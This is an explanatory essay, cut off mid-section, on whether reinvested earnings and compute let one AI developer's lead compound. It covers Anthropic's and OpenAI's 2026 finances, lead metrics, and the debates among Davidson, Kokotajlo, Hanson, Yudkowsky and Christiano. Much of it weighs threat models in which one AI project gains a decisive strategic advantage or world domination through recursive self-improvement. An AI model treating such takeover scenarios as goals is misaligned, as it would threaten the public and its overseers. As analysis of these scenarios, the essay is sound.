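# Reinvested Earnings, Compute and the Lead of a Single AI Developer

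## How AI earnings become compute, and what it means for a lead to widen

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. Both activities need computing power, or compute. Thousands of specialized chips train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, then run it each time a customer makes a request. A developer with more income can buy more compute, which lets it train better models and serve more customers, bringing in more income. Josh You and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI call this the "compute feedback loop" in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

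Several companies run this loop at once, and people disagree about whether the leader's advantage will grow. Some expect the leading company to earn more, buy more compute and pull further ahead with each cycle, perhaps until neither rivals nor governments can restrain it. Others expect its lead to shrink as rivals copy its methods, investors fund its competitors, chip makers sell to everybody and governments intervene. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because a lead can widen on one measure while it stays the same on another.

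### What happens to a dollar of revenue

Anthropic is the easiest company to follow through this loop because it published detailed accounts in November 2026, before a planned share sale. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that its revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, about twelve times the figure for the same months of 2025. Most of this came from customers who pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. A smaller part came from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

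Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar on compute and infrastructure, up from 48 cents the quarter before. Only part of that money goes toward improving the next model. Some of the chips are used to answer customers' requests ("inference"), which earns the revenue. The rest are used for research, which includes running experiments and training new models. A developer that moved every chip to research would have nothing to sell in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two uses in 2025 and gave research a larger share the year before.

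The split affects how much the loop can fund by itself. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports and calls the result somewhat speculative. On revenue of $4.5 billion, the company spent about $2.7 billion on serving customers. The remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the $4.1 billion cost of research compute, before counting $2.9 billion for staff and other items. Outside investors had to cover the rest.

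By 2026 the cycle of turning AI earnings into compute had come much closer to funding itself. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The company still had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but this was after $2.0 billion in charges for a donation program that used no cash at the time.

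Money also leaves the loop in other ways. Staff cost Anthropic $1.7 billion in the quarter, about $1.1 billion of it in shares. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services and keep a cut of the price, and OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, The Decoder reports. Customers also keep some of the gains, because price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

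Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, which buy chips from designers such as Nvidia, which buy memory from other manufacturers, and each of these firms aims to profit from the sale. So a good part of what a developer reinvests becomes its suppliers' earnings. Data centers are expensive even for a company growing this fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data center drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Anthropic's entire revenue for the quarter would have covered less than half of the up-front cost.

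### How long a turn takes

A better product can raise revenue quickly. Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code, to the public in mid-2025. The tool's annualized revenue reached $1 billion within six months and was more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic's total annualized revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, shortly after it released Claude Opus 4.5, a model that was markedly better at working through programming tasks by itself.

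Turning revenue into chips takes longer. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would lease a large batch of Broadcom chips, with deliveries starting in 2027. It announced new data centers in Texas and New York in November 2025, and some of these came into use during 2026, according to 龙's article *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Research and training then add months before the new chips yield a new model. Much of that time goes to experiments. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, with only a minority going to the final training runs of the models it released.

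A developer can get compute quickly by renting existing capacity, but at a higher price. About half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter, $5.0 billion, was for short-term capacity, which the company told investors "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Largely for that reason, revenue per dollar of compute spending fell to $1.72 from $2.08 in the second quarter. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term supply as new data centers open.

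These delays force developers to order compute before they know how much they will sell. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the dilemma. If developers order too much, their margins suffer, and if they order too little, they lose customers they cannot serve. Contract terms increase this risk because Anthropic has committed to pay for compute for years ahead, while its customers mostly pay for what they use and can often leave at short notice, as Rubio-Licht (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. Because of the delays, a company that overtakes its rival in revenue this year may also not overtake it in compute until next year or the year after, if the revenue lasts that long.

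### Three measures of a lead

Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute and the next has 80. There are at least three sensible ways to state the gap between them.

The simplest is the ratio, 100 divided by 80, or 1.25.

Another is time: how long the follower needs, at its own rate of growth, to reach the point where the leader stands today. The formula is

lag in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(follower's yearly growth factor).

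If the follower triples its compute every year, it is about 2.4 months behind. If it grows by only half each year, the same ratio of 1.25 puts it 6.6 months behind. A lead measured in months can therefore lengthen simply because the whole industry slows down. (When people say that a developer is "six months behind", they usually mean the abilities of its models. That is a different quantity, since a developer can match a rival's model with less compute if it has better methods.)

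The last measure is each developer's share of the world's AI compute. Suppose the world total is 1,000 units, so that the two hold 10% and 8%, and both triple their compute every year. Their shares will rise only if world capacity grows more slowly than that. World capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, while Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a more recent one-year figure of 2.6. After three years, the leader would hold about 15% of the world's compute at the slower pace and 7.5% at the faster one. In both cases it would still have 1.25 times as much as its rival.

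This distinction determines what reinvestment can do. The table shows the same two developers over three years, first with both tripling their compute every year and then with the leader quadrupling its compute while the follower triples its own.

| | Both grow 3x a year: compute | Gap | Ratio | Leader 4x, follower 3x: compute | Gap | Ratio | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 and 80 | 20 | 1.25 | 100 and 80 | 20 | 1.25 | 2.4 months |
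| Year 1 | 300 and 240 | 60 | 1.25 | 400 and 240 | 160 | 1.67 | 5.6 months |
| Year 2 | 900 and 720 | 180 | 1.25 | 1,600 and 720 | 880 | 2.22 | 8.7 months |
| Year 3 | 2,700 and 2,160 | 540 | 1.25 | 6,400 and 2,160 | 4,240 | 2.96 | 11.9 months |

If the leader's and the follower's compute both triple every year, the gap between them grows from 20 units to 540 in three years. The ratio stays at 1.25 and the lag at 2.4 months for as long as the growth rates match. The larger gap still matters, because some projects need a fixed amount of compute, and 540 spare units can support projects that 20 could not. But it doesn't show that the follower is dropping out of the race.

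With growth of 4x a year against 3x, the ratio after *t* years is 1.25 × (4/3)^*t*. It reaches about 3 after three years and doubles roughly every two years and five months. If both growth rates were equal, the ratio would stay at 1.25, however fast the growth.

Reinvestment alone does not widen a relative lead. If both developers earn the same from each unit of compute, reinvest the same share of their income in it and pay the same price, their compute grows by the same percentage, even though the leader adds more of it. To widen its relative lead, the leader has to grow faster, which it might do by earning more from each chip, spending a larger share of its income on compute, paying less for it or raising more from investors. Much of the disagreement about AI leads is over whether being ahead brings any of these advantages.

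The world's supply of compute also limits a developer's growth. A developer that starts with 10% of that supply and quadruples its compute every year, while the world total grows 2.6-fold a year, would own all of it in a little over five years. Well before then, either the developer's growth must slow or the world must build chips much faster.

### Who was ahead in late 2026

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale.

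Anthropic was well ahead in revenue. It reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run rate is well above its actual revenue over the past twelve months. The latest figures for both companies at about the same date are from the summer, when You and Bye put Anthropic at $65 billion (end of July) and OpenAI at over $40 billion (August).

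The two companies count revenue differently, however. When a customer buys access through a cloud service, Anthropic books the whole price as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as a cost, while OpenAI books only the part it receives. On a $100 sale where the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80. This explains some of the gap between their revenues, but not most of it. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that counting OpenAI's way would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%, which would have left it $19 billion to $21 billion ahead.

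The order was different for compute. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its middle estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first, but Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. Meta's AI lab and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, came fourth and fifth. SpaceX has built data centers very quickly and rents part of their capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google, so a company's chips don't always go toward its own models.

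*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, November 2026) finds that Anthropic's compute spending grows about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x. Anthropic's bill rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. These growth rates match those in the table, but here the company with less compute has the faster rate, so for now the difference narrows OpenAI's lead. If capacity grew in step with spending, Anthropic would draw level with OpenAI around the spring of 2027, and only then would the difference in growth rates begin to give Anthropic a lead.

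That date is only an illustration, because spending and chip capacity grow at different rates. OpenAI's capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, faster than its spending trend, while Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 reflects expensive short-term rentals as well as extra chips. It is also unclear whether the 4x will last. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing 144% the quarter before, and the company has told investors it does not expect growth to continue at similar rates.

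## The case that one developer's lead compounds

If two developers reinvest on equal terms, the ratio between them stays the same. Anyone who expects a lead to compound therefore has to explain why the leader would grow faster than its rivals, or why an unchanged lead would come to matter more. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has described how economies might grow faster as they get bigger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast, has asked what a head start of a few months is worth when progress is very fast. OpenAI has argued, mostly to investors, that its size will keep funding its growth.

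### Growth that speeds up with size

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he calls speculative, Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anybody. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years, which keeps their relative sizes fixed. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, the ratio will be the same in a century.

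He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work, to break this pattern. A country today can spend its output on more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI the machines are the workers, so more output buys more labor, which produces more output, and the growth rate itself rises. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. The equation he uses for the case where it does is

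Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k·Y₀·t).

Here Y₀ is output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* sets how much the growth rate rises with output. The equation follows from one assumption, that the growth rate at any moment equals *k* times current output (dY/dt = k·Y²). An economy twice as large therefore grows twice as fast in percentage terms, whereas with ordinary reinvestment the percentage is the same at any size.

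Suppose *k* = 0.1 and the starting sizes are 1 and 0.8, the same 1.25 ratio as between the two developers with 100 and 80 units of compute.

| Time | Larger economy | Its growth rate at that moment | Smaller economy | Its growth rate at that moment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.80 | 8% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 1.33 | 13% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 100% | 2.86 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 1,000% | 3.85 | 38% | 26 |

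The two economies diverge little in the first half of the period and almost entirely at the end. The larger economy becomes infinite at *t* = 10, so the equation must stop holding before then. Davidson expects a real leader to slow down as it reaches the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up unless the leader had already seized resources that they could no longer get.

Davidson raises several objections himself. Countries trade, so the unit that grows is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it went its own way, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before the argument works in its favor. Davidson thinks this is plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States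 to about 70%. Also, no country can make advanced chips alone. Breaking off trade might cut everyone's output to a third for a while, but a country with more than half would keep its lead, and at very high growth rates it would soon make up the loss.

Davidson is more troubled by copying, because imitating a technology is much easier than discovering it, as the leader has to do. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

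The equation requires each party's growth to depend on its own size. That is a fair description of a self-sufficient country, but it fits an AI developer less well, because a developer rents its chips, raises money from outside and hires from the same pool of researchers as its rivals. If every developer's growth depends on the size of the whole AI industry, they all speed up together and the ratio between them stays the same. The objection about trading blocs also applies to AI developers. By Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI, so they would be the larger party if they pooled their research.

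The two parties must also have the same *k*. Suppose that the smaller one can copy some of the leader's work and so gets 25% more growth out of each unit of size, which raises its *k* from 0.1 to 0.125. Both parties then grow at the same percentage rate, and the ratio of their sizes stays at 1.25 forever. If the smaller party's *k* is slightly higher, it eventually overtakes the leader. The party with the larger product of size and *k* has the higher percentage growth rate, and a modest amount of copying is enough to change which party has it.

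The world's supply of compute would also limit a developer's growth. The larger economy in the table grows tenfold between *t* = 9 and *t* = 9.9, and a developer could expand that quickly only by taking compute from others.

Davidson thinks it is easier for a company than for a country to act as a unit and refuse deals that would help its rivals, so copying would be less of a problem for a company. He still considers it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world, partly because it would also need to build an enormous amount of physical industry.

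### A head start of fixed length

Suppose that the second developer is three months behind the first. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's models are 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, times as capable. If capability doubles every month, they are 2^3, or 8, times as capable, although the leader hasn't gained a single day. ("Capability" here stands for any quantity that doubles at a steady rate, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish. A factor of 8 on such a scale need not mean eight times the economic or military power.)

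Kokotajlo built an argument on this effect in August 2019, then restated and corrected it in early 2021 in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. A "soft takeoff" is a transition to advanced AI that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together. Kokotajlo argued that, contrary to what many people thought, such a gradual transition could still leave one project far enough ahead to dominate.

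He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with a 30-year lead in technology could probably have conquered everyone else. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. No country ever got 30 years ahead. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress takes between four months and three years, and technology companies quite often lead their competitors by that long.

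The lead also has to last through the takeoff. Kokotajlo listed reasons it might even grow. Only the leader can use the discoveries it keeps secret. Big companies lobby for rules that make it harder for others to enter the market. Talented people and investors prefer the project they believe is ahead, and a product with more users may collect more data. He also listed factors that could shrink the lead, including spies, hackers, leaks, defecting staff and the income a secretive developer gives up by not selling its best work. He judged that the lead was more likely to grow than to shrink.

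That step was wrong, and Kokotajlo found the mistake himself. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 useful ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If the whole field then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead.

Whether a lead in time survives depends on where progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares developers that rely entirely on their own discoveries to two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car remains three seconds behind. The two economies in Davidson's equation show the same mechanism. The smaller one is always 2.5 units of time behind, so its output at *t* = 9 is 2.86, which the larger one reached at *t* = 6.5. The ratio of their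 outputs explodes because those 2.5 units of time contain more and more growth.

Suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader still gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as it would have been to stretch a three-year lead to 30 years in the 20th century.

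The same correction applies to the three-month lag. If capability doubles every month instead of every six months, progress is six times as fast. If the lag also shrinks sixfold, to two weeks, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower, as before. If the lag shrinks only to one month, the leader is twice as capable. The leader is eight times as capable only if the follower still takes three months to catch up.

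The lag might shrink by less than the full amount, because leaks and spying depend on people, who will not work ten times faster just because AI research does. Kokotajlo still expects this to help the leader, but he is unsure whether it would help enough. It would help less if the follower had capable AI of its own to reverse-engineer the leader's products. Kokotajlo also thinks that a company doing about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, which depends heavily on how much of the field's progress the leader makes and keeps to itself.

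Anthropic made a similar claim in a 2023 pitch to investors, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterward. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become a durable one, because AI can eventually help build smarter AI. He was writing about a lead of the United States and its allies over China, which several competing American companies could share.

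AI that improves AI had become central to Anthropic's plans by October 2026, when the company published the prospectus for its share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan as "closing the loop" in this way, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This makes automated research the most likely source of the acceleration that both Davidson's and Kokotajlo's arguments require, although rivals can automate their research too.

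### OpenAI's flywheel

OpenAI makes a version of this argument that doesn't depend on a takeoff or a 30-year lead in weapons. When it announced $122 billion of new funding in March 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the compute feedback loop its "flywheel". Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had put numbers on the idea in January, reporting compute, in gigawatts of power, next to annualized revenue in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). The last column of the table is the ratio of the two.

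| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar writes that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that the cycle "compounds." She also believes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue sooner.

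She may well be right that a shortage of compute held back sales, but three yearly figures from one company in the middle of a boom aren't enough to show it. A company also buys compute because it has revenue or expects it, and enthusiastic investors can pay for the compute before the revenue exists. OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month when it raised the $122 billion, so investors committed about five years of revenue at that rate. Compute and revenue would have risen together in any of these cases.

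Even if every extra gigawatt did cause $10 billion of extra revenue, this would not give OpenAI an advantage over its rivals, who might earn as much or more per gigawatt. OpenAI became about ten times larger between 2023 and 2025, yet it earned almost the same amount per gigawatt and kept growing about threefold a year. Under Davidson's equation, a party ten times larger would have a growth rate ten times higher. OpenAI's figures look more like ordinary exponential growth, in which the rate does not depend on size. Chips also do more work per watt each year. Measured in H100-equivalents, OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025, so its revenue per unit of computing probably fell.

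OpenAI would need returns that improve with scale to pull away from a smaller rival, and it claims to have them. In March, it said that better infrastructure and models would lower its costs while raising revenue per unit of compute. In August, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gave the example of Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI had designed for running models. On a public benchmark, Jalapeño handled more work per kilowatt at its peak than the commercial systems in the comparison.

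The economic reasoning behind this is sound, because designing a chip or training a model costs about the same whether ten million people use it or a hundred million. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop. A developer with $50 billion of revenue spends 20% of it on the model, and one with $25 billion spends 40%. The larger developer can keep the difference, or it can also spend 40% and put $20 billion into its next model. This is a much better reason to expect a widening ratio than the parallel growth of compute and revenue. The argument is weaker if investors will cover the smaller developer's costs, or if competition pushes the savings into lower prices. Friar promises to pass efficiency gains on to users, and OpenAI can't reinvest the money its customers save this way.

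In April 2026, OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo comparing itself with Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026), the memo followed Anthropic's announcement of a more powerful model called Mythos. Its subject line was "Compute is the ballgame" (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. It estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI expected its own capacity to reach the low double digits within a year and 30 gigawatts by 2030, and called its expansion "materially ahead and widening."

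Under OpenAI's projections, the gap widens from 0.5 gigawatts to several, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's relative lead would grow. OpenAI had about 1.36 times Anthropic's capacity in 2025. If "low double digits" means 10 to 12 gigawatts when Anthropic has 7 to 8, the ratio would be between 1.25 and 1.7. The figures for Anthropic are also estimates by OpenAI, a competitor, written to persuade investors.

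But Anthropic's sales exceeded OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, the quarter in which OpenAI sent the memo, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had also made a small operating profit, despite having less compute. OpenAI could fairly reply that compute did become a constraint, since Anthropic later paid high prices for short-term capacity. Still, Anthropic had the income to pay those prices and to order more, so the flywheel was helping the company that was behind in compute. EconoTimes reports that by November Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, and expected to incur about half of this by the end of 2030.

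### Assumptions behind all three arguments

Davidson's, Kokotajlo's and OpenAI's arguments all depend on the leader keeping most of its discoveries to itself, at least for long enough to use them. Davidson says so explicitly, and Kokotajlo's correction relies on it. For OpenAI's argument to hold, customers must keep paying for the leader's models even when a rival offers something similar for less. How long the leader must keep its discoveries to itself depends on the pace of progress. A secret that lasts six months is worth much more in an industry where capability doubles monthly than in a slow-moving one.

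They also assume that a developer's growth depends mainly on its own resources. If investors will fund a follower for what it might become, its present size matters much less. The leader also needs enough chips, electricity and customers to keep growing, and its suppliers must not raise prices so much that they absorb its extra profit. Governments must not intervene either. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, and he thinks a company trying to outgrow the world would have to lobby hard to keep its own government from stepping in.

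Finally, the leader can't be much worse than its rivals at turning resources into progress and sales. Anthropic had roughly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity in 2025, by OpenAI's own estimate, but overtook it in revenue within months because it sold more with less capacity. The leader doesn't have to be better than its rivals, though, which is why people who accept these arguments worry that a small or accidental lead could decide the outcome.

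## The case that rivals, investors and governments erode a lead

People who expect leads to shrink doubt that any technology company is as self-sufficient as those who expect leads to compound assume. A developer learns from its rivals, sells to customers who can study its products, and depends on money and chips that others control.

### Innovation that comes from many firms

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 over whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange, along with a live debate from 2011.

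Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help itself build better ones. In 1968 the team first showed the public a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Engelbart's ideas remained influential for a long time, but his team never came close to displacing any competitors.

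Hanson reasoned that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users, so a company that shuts itself off from that community loses more than it gains by secrecy. He added that the best firm's lead is wider if winning once makes it easier to win again or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrower if information leaks, if firms follow common standards or if they need each other's products.

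Hanson saw some support for this in history. Early humans displaced their nearest competitors almost completely. When farming arrived, about half of its spread came from farmers taking new territory and half from their neighbors copying them. The first industrial regions gained an advantage, but they needed trading partners, and others could copy them too. These are only three cases, and Hanson called the evidence weak.

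Applied to AI, the argument depends on what makes a system capable. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the large body of specific knowledge and skills it contains. If progress comes mainly from content and developers share much of it, the whole industry can grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead through architecture, a project would need many deep insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million (2^20), and Hanson thought even that would be far too little.

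But Hanson was arguing against the idea of a tiny project taking over the world within weeks. A company that already earns tens of billions of dollars needs a far smaller advantage to pull away, so the calculation has little bearing on large developers. His point about shared progress still applies to them.

Yudkowsky replied that a company can reduce its dependence on others. A company that buys its chips and electricity can't improve either one, so its improvements compound only in the work it does itself. The more of its supply chain it takes over, the more its improvements compound. He described three possible worlds. In the first, technology advances so smoothly that nobody dominates even if everyone keeps secrets. In the second, a secretive leader would pull ahead, but sharing keeps everybody close. In the third, progress contains cliffs, where a single discovery lets one developer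 leave the rest behind even if they had all shared until then. He thought AI belonged in the third.

In 2011 he supported this by observing that AI projects reused so little of each other's work that they resembled separate species. That comparison fits today's developers poorly. In the Forethought post on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers copied American training techniques and improved on them. It remains uncertain how much of a leading developer's progress still comes from outside, and whether its own progress consists of many small improvements or a few that rivals can't reproduce.

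### A continuous advance

In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason to expect close competition. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If that version is almost as useful, the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the best system arrives. Christiano called this a "slow takeoff", which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even the four-year doubling would require growth of about 19% a year.

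He also put the argument in terms of money, in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss. Suppose someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because they would earn enormous profits for six months. Whoever trained the more powerful AI would therefore enter a market full of wealthy competitors with good AI of their own.

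Supporters of this view also expect rivals only slightly weaker than the leader to form coalitions against it, according to Kokotajlo (2019), who summarizes their argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before responding to it.

If progress is continuous, a slightly weaker system exists shortly before each new one, but the same company could have built both. Other developers will be close behind only if the profits at each stage attract them and they can build something similar.

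Yudkowsky's main objection is that a small improvement in a design can have a huge effect. He compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes some average number of further splits. Over 10,000 rounds, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 if that number is 0.999, and grows by about the same factor if it is 1.001. Likewise, a leader's AI might be just good enough at AI research for its improvements to build on each other, while a rival's AI falls just short. He also asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value.

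He concedes that an industry may earn plenty of money before its most important invention. He and Christiano disagree about how much less a model earns if it is slightly worse than the best. Followers can finance their next attempt if such a model earns only slightly less, but not if it earns almost nothing, however smoothly the technology improves.

### When the others combine

The strength of Davidson's trading-bloc objection depends on whether the smaller parties combine. Suppose three developers start with 40, 35 and 25 units of resources, and each grows at a rate of *k* times its resources, where *k* is 0.001. The largest initially grows at 4% and the others at 3.5% and 2.5%. If the smaller two pool their resources, both initially grow at 6%.

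| | Leader | Other two together | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Time 15, others separate | 100 | 114 | 47% |
| Time 15, others pooled | 100 | 600 | 14% |
| Time 24, others separate | 1,000 | 281 | 78% |

The leader does equally well in both cases at time 15, but its share is 47% in one and 14% in the other. With less than half of the total, it can outgrow each rival separately but never all of them combined.

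A leader in this position can try to prevent the coalition. With 40 units, it could offer the 25-unit developer a better deal than the 35-unit developer does, and the new pair would hold 65 units against 35. A leader that already has more than half can threaten to stop trading altogether to get better terms. Davidson also thinks it could withdraw from trade gradually, so that its growth slows for a while but its output never falls.

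Potential partners have reason to be wary, though. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal resources. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might prefer a rule that nobody may outgrow anyone else. Davidson doubts that such a rule would stop a bloc with a common ideology or a way to make binding promises. It also wouldn't stop a single country, whose government can prevent half of its economy from breaking away. A company is less secure, since its researchers can leave for a rival.

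Competing AI developers rarely agree to pool their research, so the objection depends on what they share without an agreement, such as publications and suppliers. The objection fails if the leader uses these shared resources but adds nothing to them.

### Copying and selling

Copying usually costs less than discovery. During the 20th century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States, partly because they could adopt existing technologies. If copying an advance costs a fifth as much as making it, a developer with a fifth of the leader's research budget can match every advance after some delay. Copying alone will never put that developer ahead, but it can stop the gap from growing.

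The best reply is that a fast enough leader will have moved further ahead by the time rivals finish copying its work. Yudkowsky imagined a team whose digital researchers think 10,000 times as fast as people. For them, a 50-minute head start is worth nearly a year of work, and they can spend that year making themselves faster still. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo adds that spies had an easier time in the Industrial Revolution because they had decades and an entire economy to steal from. An AI developer could keep its ideas inside one company, and the critical period might last only a few years or even months. The leader's advantage still depends largely on whether copying speeds up as much as discovery does.

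The sales that finance the leader's reinvestment loop also help its rivals. Competitors can train their models on the answers the leader sells. If the product is a robot or a chip, they can buy one and take it apart.

Davidson expects the leaks to be large because AI is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside any one country. An American AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have, which would leave the robots and some of the know-how in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German manufacturers might also keep most of the profit. An AI company with no competitors could charge far more and keep most of the profit itself.

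A leader could respond by selling only its older models and using the best one internally. This would protect its methods, but the leader could do it without losing sales only for about as long as its lead lasts. If the nearest rival is three months behind and sells its best model immediately, a leader that waits six months to release its own will be offering customers the worse product after the first three. Davidson raises the possibility that companies could also instruct their AIs not to help customers copy the technology, but rivals would still learn from the product itself. The leader's choice depends on how much income it would lose by holding back and how much its rivals learn from what it sells.

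### Investors who back the follower

Outside investment can let a developer spend more on compute than its income alone would allow. Suppose a leader has $50 billion of income, a follower has $10 billion, and each spends 40% of its income on compute. The leader then spends $20 billion and the follower $4 billion. Another $16 billion from investors would let the follower match the leader's spending.

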